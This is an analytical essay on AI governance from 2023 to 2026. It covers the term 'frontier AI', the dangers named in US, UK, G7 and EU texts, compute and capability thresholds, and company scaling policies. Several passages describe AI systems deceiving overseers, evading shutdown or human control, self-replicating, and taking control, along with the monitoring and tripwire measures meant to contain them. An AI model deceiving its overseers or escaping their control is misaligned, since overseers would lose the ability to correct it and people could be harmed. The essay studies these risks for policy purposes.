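The word "frontier" appeared in a White House document on 21 July, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments on safety. Commitments about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", and the companies promised to create or join a forum on frontier AI safety. Five days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. According to Making Science Public, the Forum was concerned with models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

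Britain's Taskforce shifted towards safety research before it changed its name. In June the government appointed as its chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called in the *Financial Times* that April for a slower race to "God-like AI". The government's appointment notice, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put "vital AI safety research" among the body's main tasks, so the industrial policy of April had already become secondary. In August the government's press release announcing Bletchley Park as the summit site used "frontier AI" freely.

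On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) took its new name in its first progress report, citing "potentially significant frontier risks". Hogarth's examples were systems that approach human skill at writing software, which could make cyberattacks worse, and systems that get better at modelling biology. Twelve days later, a minister told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

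The Taskforce adopted the term and also brought in some of the people who had written the papers. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, both co-authors of the May paper, joined the advisory board. Divya Siddarth, who had worked on both papers, came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit she had co-founded.

### From dangerous models to the best models

The British government changed its definition of frontier AI within three weeks of the renaming. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) gives the version of 7 September as highly capable foundation models whose dangerous capabilities could be "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". The same wording had appeared on 10 July in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, by three people who co-wrote the July paper.

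On 25 September, the UK government published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event. Its definition of frontier AI no longer mentions danger. The definition covers very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

| Date in 2023 | Source of the definition | A frontier model is one that ... | Test |
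|---|---|---|---|
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | is close to or beyond the most capable existing models, and differs from others | Rank and novelty |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | could pose "severe risks to public safety" | Possible danger |
| 10 July | Centre for the Governance of AI | could "severely threaten public safety and global security" | Possible danger |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | exceeds the most advanced existing models | Rank |
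| 7 September | UK government, on renaming the Taskforce | could "severely threaten public safety and global security" | Possible danger |
| 25 September | UK government, for the summit | matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | Rank |

The summit introduction gives no reason for the switch, but says its definition builds on others "used by various civil society and corporate actors". The corporate source is evidently the Frontier Model Forum, whose definition also required models to exceed the best existing ones and perform a wide variety of tasks. The July paper had already reported that some of its authors preferred to define frontier AI by novel and broad capabilities, because under a definition based on danger, someone must estimate the danger before knowing whether the rules apply. This objection is serious, and the paper does not claim to answer it. It acknowledges that its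 own definition is too imprecise for regulation.

The words "match or" extend the British definition to the most advanced models of the day. Taken literally, the Forum's definition covers no existing model, because none can exceed the most advanced one on the market. The White House commitments had a similar scope, so both applied to future models. Because of the British wording, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, could give the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Under the definition of early September, listing ChatGPT would have meant asserting that it might threaten global security.

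This probably made the term easier to agree on. A company, or a government with an AI industry to protect, can accept that a model is among the best without admitting that it is dangerous. Whether it is dangerous becomes a separate question, to be settled by evidence. In a report for the summit, the government's science office, GO-Science (2023), adopted "the government's chosen definition" and only afterwards added that such systems "can exhibit dangerous capabilities". The Bletchley Declaration kept the phrase "match or exceed", and the UK government, as chair of the summit, reported that the countries had reached "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI".

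Because the definition compares models with the best of "today", the category changes over time. A model that equalled the best of 2023 was frontier AI then and is well behind now, though any help it could give a poisoner has not shrunk. This is a practical difficulty because progress has been fast. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, as the Taskforce's successor is now called, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Fixing "today" at the autumn of 2023 would stop the category from moving, but it would then fill with models that are no longer remarkable. A definition based on danger avoids both problems, because a model would leave the category only when society had better defences or a better understanding of the risk.

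British officials seem to have noticed that an AI system can be dangerous without being among the most advanced. The UK government extended the summit's scope to some narrow systems with potentially dangerous capabilities, which its definition of frontier AI would have left out.

### Who coined the term?

An argument over the term's origin began on social media two weeks before the summit. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wrote that OpenAI had coined "Frontier AI", that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda, and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, asked Stilgoe for his source. He said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", though he understood that the term was in use earlier.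 Making Science Public reports the exchange, which prompted Nerlich's search.

The authors' affiliations bear on both sides of it.

| | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | *Frontier AI Regulation* |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies (number of authors) | Google DeepMind (10), OpenAI (2), Anthropic (1) | OpenAI (4), Google DeepMind (2), Microsoft (1), Cohere For AI (1) |
| Think tanks and non-profits | Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Collective Intelligence Project, Alignment Research Center | Centre for the Governance of AI, Center for a New American Security, Brookings Institution, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Convergence Analysis, Centre for International Governance Innovation, Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, Collective Intelligence Project |
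| Universities and research institutes | Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge, Montréal, Mila | Virginia, Cambridge (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk), Washington, Harvard (with its GETTING-Plurality Network), Toronto (with its Schwartz Reisman Institute), Vector Institute, California (Los Angeles) |
| Law firm | None | Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld |
| Authors with a company affiliation | 13 of 21 | 8 of 24 |

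Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that company staff were a minority on the July paper, even if one counts Yonadav Shavit of Harvard as a ninth because he worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. But the paper credits only three people with writing and research as well as setting its direction, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The third, Markus Anderljung, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Company staff were the majority on the May paper, which already had a loose definition, though most of them came from Google DeepMind.

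The evidence does not support the claim that OpenAI coined "frontier AI". The phrase was in print by 2018, and a team led from Google DeepMind was defining the frontier before the July paper came out. Someone at OpenAI may have used the term in its new sense even earlier, but Stilgoe's post, as quoted by Making Science Public, offers no evidence of that. It is fairer to say that people at two or three companies and a handful of non-profits and universities, many of whom worked together, gave an old phrase its new meaning.

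Stilgoe's claim about the agenda does not depend on who coined the phrase, and there is more evidence for it. Company staff had a large share in both papers, and the government's final definition is close to the one that four companies had announced in July. But the government's first definition came from a non-profit, and most of the Taskforce's outside partners were non-profits too. Hogarth wanted the government to develop its own tests because companies should not be "marking their own homework". The July paper also proposed fines and licences, which companies would not obviously want. These could still benefit the leading companies, since small rivals find a licence harder to get. Anderljung and colleagues had raised this objection themselves, warning that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that rules which draw on private-sector expertise might favour industry.

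## Which dangers do the official texts of 2023 name?

The phrase "frontier AI" identifies which models a government worries about, but not what it fears they might do. The official texts that appeared between July and December 2023 list those dangers, and every list includes biological dangers and cyberattacks. Only one text discusses a threat to humanity's existence, and it carries a notice that it is not government policy.

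This section covers seven texts. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) contains the promises that seven companies made in July. Two British papers prepared for the November summit: *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (UK government, 2023), a discussion paper, and *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the UK government's science office. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On the same day the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The summit's own text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), followed two days later. The seventh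 text, *Recital 110* (European Commission), is a paragraph from the preamble of the EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December and the EU adopted in 2024.

### Weapons, cyberattack and harm to society

| Text | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "bias and discrimination" |
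| UK government discussion paper, October | "design biological or chemical weapons" | "larger scale cyber intrusion" | "Labour market disruption", bias, a degraded "information environment" |
| UK government, Annex A, October | "terrorist groups trying to develop bioweapons", in a scenario | "enabling cyber-attacks or fraud" | "harmful or biased decisions" |
| Executive order (Federal Register), 30 October | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" |
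| G7 code, 30 October | Lower barriers to weapons, "including for non-state actors" | "Offensive cyber capabilities" | "harmful bias and discrimination", threats to "democratic values" |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Risks in "biotechnology", with no mention of weapons | Risks in "cybersecurity" | "disinformation", with fairness and privacy in an earlier paragraph |
| Recital 110, agreed December | "barriers to entry can be lowered" | "offensive cyber capabilities" | "harmful bias and discrimination", "disinformation" |

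Some of this agreement is copying. In its text, the White House asks companies to test how AI systems could make it easier to start on "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 governments reused the phrase in their code, added nuclear weapons to the biological, chemical and radiological ones, and dropped the comma between "design" and "acquisition". Recital 110 lacks the comma too, so the EU's drafters evidently worked from the G7 code. They openly attribute the recital's list to "international approaches". Because the three texts describe the danger in the same words, they are closer to one judgement repeated twice than to three separate assessments.

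The Bletchley Declaration has the mildest wording. In it, governments said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they did not say whether the danger in biotechnology would come from a terrorist, a state or a laboratory accident. The executive order is much more specific. It is about "non-experts" who want to make a weapon but don't know how.

Of the seven texts, the British discussion paper gives the most evidence on biology, and that evidence was mixed. Models could already explain how to obtain dangerous materials, help to troubleshoot laboratory experiments and, when connected to laboratory robots, direct the work. But the paper acknowledged that nobody knew whether models helped more than an ordinary web search, because the studies had not controlled for this. Experts disagreed about how large the risk would become, and the effect of existing systems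 was "still limited". The official concern about bioweapons in 2023 therefore rested largely on a forecast. When governments turned from superintelligence to misuse, the danger in biology was also unproven by the British government's own account, but it was easier to picture, and security officials already had people working on it.

There was more evidence for the danger of cyberattacks. Criminals were using AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted, and AI had helped to write viruses that change over time to avoid detection. Even here, the same paper called the help from current models limited, because those models often gave wrong or useless answers. The White House and G7 texts, unlike recital 110, add that cyber skills have defensive uses and that a developer might properly include them in a system.

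The lists still include harm to society. The White House list that names radiological weapons also names bias. The G7 code states bluntly that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety or human rights. The executive order has whole principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, but its narrow definition of a dangerous model leaves out social harms.

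In its discussion paper, the UK government described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI, which would "permanently deny us and future generations" its benefits. This resembles Bostrom's permanent loss of humanity's potential, but here the loss would happen because people are too wary of AI to use it.

### Evasion of human control, alignment and extinction

The texts differ much more on what an AI system might do against people's wishes. The underlying problem is alignment, or getting a system to pursue what people intend.

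| Text | Deception or evasion of human control | Alignment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | None | None | None |
| UK government discussion paper | "coherent lies in simple deception games" | "unsolved technical research problem" | Loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic" |
| UK government, Annex A | "evade shut down or human oversight" | "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled" | "could pose an existential threat" |
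| Executive order (Federal Register) | "evasion of human control or oversight" | Not in the definition of a dangerous model | Not in the definition of a dangerous model |
| G7 code | None | None | None; a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city" |
| Bletchley Declaration | Only "deceptive content" | "alignment with human intent" | None; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Recital 110 | None, though a model's "level of autonomy" affects the risk | "alignment with human intent" | None; "up to an entire city" |

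The executive order has the clearest clause on deception. It defines a dual-use foundation model as a large, broadly capable model that performs well, or that somebody could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are weapons, cyberattack, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had listed all three among their examples of dangerous capabilities in July. The definition does not include their fourth example, persuasive disinformation.

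A model counts as dual-use even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained why in a 2023 CNAS commentary: anyone who has the model can train such safeguards away, often for a few hundred dollars. This reasoning makes sense for weapons and cyberattack, where the danger comes from the user. It fits the third example less well, because a model that deceives its overseers is dangerous even if nobody has tampered with it.

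The order also defines AI using the OECD's old phrase "human-defined objectives", which fits poorly with its clause on systems that escape human control through deception. The mismatch probably bothered nobody, because the definition came from an existing statute and the clause from the new debate.

The 28 countries at Bletchley, including China and Saudi Arabia, accepted a mention of alignment two days after seven allied democracies had left it out of the G7 code. This is surprising, because a larger and more divided group would be expected to be more cautious. The wording of the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", helps to explain it. A government could agree to this whether it feared rogue superintelligence or had in mind a rude chatbot. The UK government had suggested that biased models are a kind of alignment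 problem, because they behave in ways that their developers did not intend.

The discussion paper describes two routes to loss of control. In the first, people could hand over one decision after another because AI is cheaper or better, until taking control back becomes too difficult. The government compares this with climate change, which is hard to stop even when many people see it happening. In the second, an AI system could take control itself, which would require both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures.

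The disposition could come from a person, such as a terrorist who gives a system a harmful objective or someone who believes that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor. It could also come from a goal that nobody intended, because many possible goals are easier to reach with more influence and less human interference. This last argument comes from the older literature, but it can be made without the word "superintelligence". The Bletchley split between intentional misuse and unintended loss of control is too neat, because a person could deliberately cause a loss of control.

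The UK government cited only early signs of AI's ability to influence people. In one online study, 1,500 people agreed with an opinionated language model's view considerably more often after writing about a topic with its help. A user of a companion chatbot described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships". The government concluded that such abilities were not yet enough to pose a significant risk, and called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

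### Self-replication and "training other models"

Asilomar principle 22 covers systems that "recursively self-improve or self-replicate". It refers to rapid growth in "quality or quantity" because self-improvement makes a system better and self-replication makes more copies of it. Most of the official texts of 2023 kept self-replication, but self-improvement is harder to find in them.

| Text | Self-replication | Self-improvement, or the nearest thing to it | What the text asks for |
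|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22, 2017 | "self-replicate" | "recursively self-improve" | "strict safety and control measures" |
| White House commitments | "make copies of themselves" | None | "significant attention" in testing |
| UK government discussion paper | "persist, replicate, and adapt in cyberspace" | AI systems that "accelerate AI progress" | More research |
| UK government, Annex A | "self-replication" | "Self-improvement" | Nothing; it is an analysis |
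| Executive order (Federal Register) | "self-replication or propagation" | None in the reporting clause | A report on any tests the developer has run |
| G7 code | "making copies of themselves" | "training other models" | Attention "as appropriate" |
| Bletchley Declaration | None | None | Nothing on this point |
| Recital 110 | "making copies of themselves" | "training other models" | "attention" |

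Governments changed the trigger for concern as well as the wording. The Asilomar principle depends on what a designer intends, while the White House text refers to a model's "capacity" to copy itself, which a tester can look for whatever the developer intended. This is an improvement, because a rule about design would miss an ability that appeared by accident. In 2023 no AI system could survive and copy itself on its own, according to the British discussion paper, but researchers had found that AI agents could do some of the tasks involved.

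The duty got weaker in exchange, as "strict safety and control measures" became "attention". The Asilomar "must" bound nobody, however, so strict wording was easy to adopt. The executive order required more than attention, because its reporting requirement was mandatory. But it listed self-replication by name only until officials had written guidance on testing. Even during that period, a company had to report only the results of tests it had carried out, so one that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report.

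The G7 governments added the words "training other models" to the American list. One reason to read this phrase as the new name for self-improvement is that it appears next to self-replication in the G7 code, as self-improvement does in principle 22. The phrase also fits I. J. Good's original argument rather well. His ultraintelligent machine designed a better machine rather than rebuilding itself, and a model that trains its own successor does the same.

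In Annex A, UK government scientists suggested that a first step toward self-improvement could be using AI to produce training data or to give another model feedback during its training. They also listed "some capability to self-improve post-deployment" among the abilities that future systems would need to fully meet the definition of frontier AI. Here they treated self-improvement as ordinary progress, but some pages later they named it as one of the capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely.

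But "training other models" lacks most of what made recursive self-improvement alarming. The phrase doesn't imply that the new model is better than the old one, that the process repeats, or that each round goes faster. It also covers things that had already happened without an intelligence explosion. The UK government discussion paper gives the example of Alpaca, an openly released model that was trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but didn't have the same safety features. If the drafters had that sort of thing in mind, the clause is about the spread of models without safeguards and has little to do with Good's idea.

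The G7 code does not explain the phrase, so either reading is possible, but it seems to replace part of the older idea. A regulator worried about recursive self-improvement can use it to ask about the first step of the loop, when one model trains another. Only the British papers describe the loop itself. The discussion paper describes how AI could speed up AI research and leave "less time to prepare for the associated risks". That paper, too, carries a notice that it is not government policy.

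The largest harm in the G7 code is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". People recover from such a disaster, so it is not an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. The drafters also put "self-replicating" in quotation marks, as the Americans had done and the EU did after them. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* therefore goes too far when it calls the code a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence as nuclear war does, although the worry about self-replication did come from people who hold that view.

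### Texts that kept the older words

In the Annex A section "AI and existential risk", the UK government scientists, who had consulted more than 50 experts, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat. They immediately added that many experts thought this very unlikely. The double negative is careful but rather weak, since it could apply to a great many things. However, the scientists also explained what would have to happen, which no other official text of that autumn did in comparable detail. A model would have to gain or be given control over systems such as weapons or finance, and then use them while making every countermeasure fail.

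Officials described three ways an existential catastrophe might come about. In the first, which is the scenario of the older literature, a self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off. In the second, competition leaves a single company so far ahead that its model runs many essential systems, which then fail together. In the third, people come to depend on systems that they do not understand and cannot give up. The second and third scenarios do not require a superintelligence, so even officials who kept the phrase "existential risk" had partly separated it from the superintelligence Bostrom described in 2014.

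The word "superintelligence" does occur in Annex A, in one of five fictional scenarios for 2030. In that scenario, a company launches a service that it calls artificial general intelligence, and "some researchers" think the system could set off the "uncontrolled development of a superintelligence" if it began to improve its own code. The scientists insisted that scenarios are not predictions. They were also sceptical of people who announced that general AI was near, because many of these people had a commercial interest in it.

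Their practical advice resembles the White House's in 2016. They thought that work on today's risks would help prepare for some future ones, and that concentrating on unpredictable dangers at the expense of clear ones would be inefficient. They also listed measures aimed at the older worry, including tripwires that shut a system down when it behaves in unintended ways, and a duty to report the training of very large models. Experts disagreed about whether the technical measures would work.

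California's ACR 96, a 2023 resolution, keeps the older wording by reprinting the Asilomar principles. The "whereas" clauses of its preamble include "recursively self-improve" and the sentence on superintelligence. The legislature adopted its predecessor in 2018, though it is uncertain whether both houses adopted ACR 96. Adoption would have had no legal effect, but it would show that a resolution with this wording could still pass.

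Of the older terms, "extinction", "superintelligence" and "self-improvement" were therefore most likely to remain in texts that committed nobody to anything. Concern about loss of control, however, appeared in a presidential order and in a declaration that 28 countries accepted.

### Which clauses have legal force?

Most of these clauses were never legally binding. The companies' commitments were voluntary and were meant to last until regulations covered much the same issues. The G7 code is also voluntary, and the Bletchley Declaration is a statement of intent.

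The executive order did create duties, but they lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order, including its definition with the clause on deception, on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His own order 14409, of June 2026, creates a class of "covered frontier models". Officials use classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models belong to it, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Developers may then choose to give the government access 30 days before release. Of the three dangers in the 2023 definition, only cyberattack determines which models the new order covers.

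The position in the EU is better, though less direct. Recital 110 explains the AI Act and imposes no duty by itself, but the Act's articles require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* applies only to these developers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting called the Code a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. A company can decline to sign it, but must then meet the same legal duty in some other way.

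A company that does sign must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as follows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company has to estimate how likely and how severe each danger is, decide whether the level is acceptable, and repeat the process with new safeguards until it is. The Code is less definite about the other dangers from recital 110. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must also identify and list further risks, for instance to fundamental rights, critical sectors or democratic processes. The Code doesn't automatically require a full assessment of each of these for every model. Bias and privacy, which appeared in the same sentence as bioweapons in 2023, now rank below them, and self-replication has no category of its own.

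California's SB 53, a binding law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit these risks.

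These are the three dangers of the revoked executive order, with some ordinary crimes added. The word "catastrophic" already appeared beside "existential" in Asilomar principle 21, but the scale of harm it describes has changed. Shevlane and colleagues had set the threshold for an extreme risk at tens of thousands of deaths, while California set its threshold for a catastrophic risk at 51 deaths or serious injuries. The law is also narrower than the order on escape from human control. Under the order, the ability to escape through deception could be enough to make a model dual-use, whereas SB 53 counts escape as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to casualties or damage on that scale.

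## How do thresholds work, and what did they replace?

Since 2023, lawmakers and AI companies have mostly used thresholds to decide when a developer has to act on a danger, which a list of dangers doesn't specify. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold. A capability threshold is more directly related to the danger, but capabilities are much harder to measure.

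### Counting operations

The American executive order of October 2023 used compute to decide who had to report. According to the official text on GovInfo, companies working on potential dual-use foundation models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Secretary of Commerce wrote more precise conditions, this duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The White House gave no reason in the order for the lower threshold, but a biology model can presumably be useful to a weapon-maker at a much smaller size than a chatbot can.

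Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because real clusters run below their maximum. Officials would therefore have known the locations of clusters that could reach the threshold within weeks, much as Bill Hibbard had suggested in 2017.

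The EU set its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and gave it a different legal effect. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law as of July 2026 presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model in that class by its own decision, whatever its compute. A developer can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

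European lawmakers described compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", not as a danger in itself, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act and its recitals. Compute is also a convenient measure because developers reserve computing power well ahead, so they often know that a model will cross the threshold before it exists. The recital on notification, in the same copy, gives them two weeks from then to tell the EU's AI Office.

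| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, models in general | 10^26 operations | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| US order, biological sequence models | 10^23 operations | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| US order, computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Report of location and capacity | Revoked |
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations, and able to generate language | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force |
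| EU, models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force, under review |

A rough formula for language models shows what these numbers mean:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

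Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and that much data would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is more than three times the EU line and about a third of the American one. The developer would have had to notify Brussels, but would have had nothing to report to Washington on the strength of its compute. With the same data, a model crosses the EU line at about 110 billion parameters and the American line at about 1.1 trillion. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these only the active part goes into the formula.)

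### From a test result to a safeguard

AI companies developed capability thresholds before any law used them. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the policy originally worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability in advance and matched each one with safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

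Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company tested a model for a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If the model fell well short of the threshold, Anthropic could release it with the existing safeguards. If the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic first had to install the stricter Level 3 safeguards and then test again to confirm that the model did not need more.

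Testing did not always follow the policy. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and they were small. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because without them a model can score below a threshold it is able to cross.

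The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has a table of thresholds. The lowest one for biology and chemistry covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic filters users' questions and the model's answers, exempts only trusted users, pays people who find ways around the filters, and uses security controls. A higher threshold concerns new weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. Another covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and it depends partly on how much access people have given those systems.

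The link between threshold and safeguard is looser than it was in 2023. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It has also stopped basing its recommendations on fixed Safety Levels, and now asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but the company had competitors in 2023 too, so the argument doesn't explain why it made the promises.

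OpenAI's framework leaves even more to its managers. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analysed the April 2025 version. OpenAI prioritised tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal group recommends safeguards when a model reaches the "High" or "Critical" level, but the chief executive can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, but the chief executive co-led it at the time. The paper concluded that the framework "requests" some evaluations and "demands" none. That is a fair reading of the text, although OpenAI could still run the evaluations without being required to.

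In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. Reaching the Critical level thus restricted who could use the model for what, but did not prevent its release.

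### What the thresholds replaced

Asilomar principle 22 had asked for strict controls on systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves. A rule based on purpose works when a system has a definite one, and the EU still classes programs for scoring loans or marking exams as high-risk because of their intended use. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a program to a supersonic aircraft and a general-purpose model to a powerful jet engine that could be installed in many kinds of craft. A rule based on purpose doesn't suit a general-purpose model, because the model can have dangerous abilities that nobody intended.

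With thresholds, officials also don't have to settle an argument about the future, because people who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible can still agree that a training run used 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Unlike Principle 22, a threshold relies on a figure that officials can check against contracts and electricity bills, and they can penalise a company that reports it falsely.

Thresholds fit less easily with principle 19, which warned against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. They are consistent with it in one way, since they assume no limit on what models above the threshold can do. But whoever sets a compute threshold assumes that models below it are probably not dangerous enough to warrant attention. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, though it becomes less so each time researchers find a way to make small models more capable.

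A threshold sets the point where a duty starts, and a developer that meets the duty may continue to the next threshold. Neither the American order nor the AI Act sets a level of compute at which training must stop permanently. The Asilomar signatories did not name a stopping point either, but they did say in principle 23 what superintelligence should be for. A rule that starts at 10^25 operations does not address whether building a superintelligence would be wise at all.

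### Recursive self-improvement becomes "AI R&D"

One of the 2017 concerns, AI self-improvement, got its own threshold. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed the ability to build AI systems as a dangerous capability, and the companies made it a category to test. OpenAI calls this category "AI Self-improvement", which is nearly the Asilomar phrase, and Anthropic calls it AI R&D (research and development).

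In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could make AI progress dramatically faster. In February 2026, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". This is a serious admission because the main attraction of a threshold is that people can agree on whether a model has crossed it.

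The July 2026 policy defines only the higher level. A model reaches that level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, compared with a baseline without much help from AI, for reasons plausibly related to automated research. Anthropic adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

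Anthropic gives an example of what it means for progress to double. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before, and better algorithms make each operation worth three times as much. Together these make a ninefold gain in one year, or an 81-fold gain in two. Progress has doubled if the 81-fold gain arrives in one year. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not be enough, because some of the work may depend on things that researchers can't speed up, such as the supply of chips.

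Anthropic's definition keeps more of I. J. Good's idea than the phrase "training other models" in the G7 code did. It requires that the trend, if it continues, "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". It therefore includes both the feedback loop and a rate at which to worry about it, but not an intelligence explosion or where the loop would end. Its weakness is that somebody has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which gets harder the more AI helps.

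Anthropic thinks a developer that reaches this threshold should be able to show that even a hostile state could not steal its models, that no insider, "including the company's CEO", could misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. These are recommendations for the whole industry, so Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. Its own plans include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and publishing reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

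In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The same month, OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. It also reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

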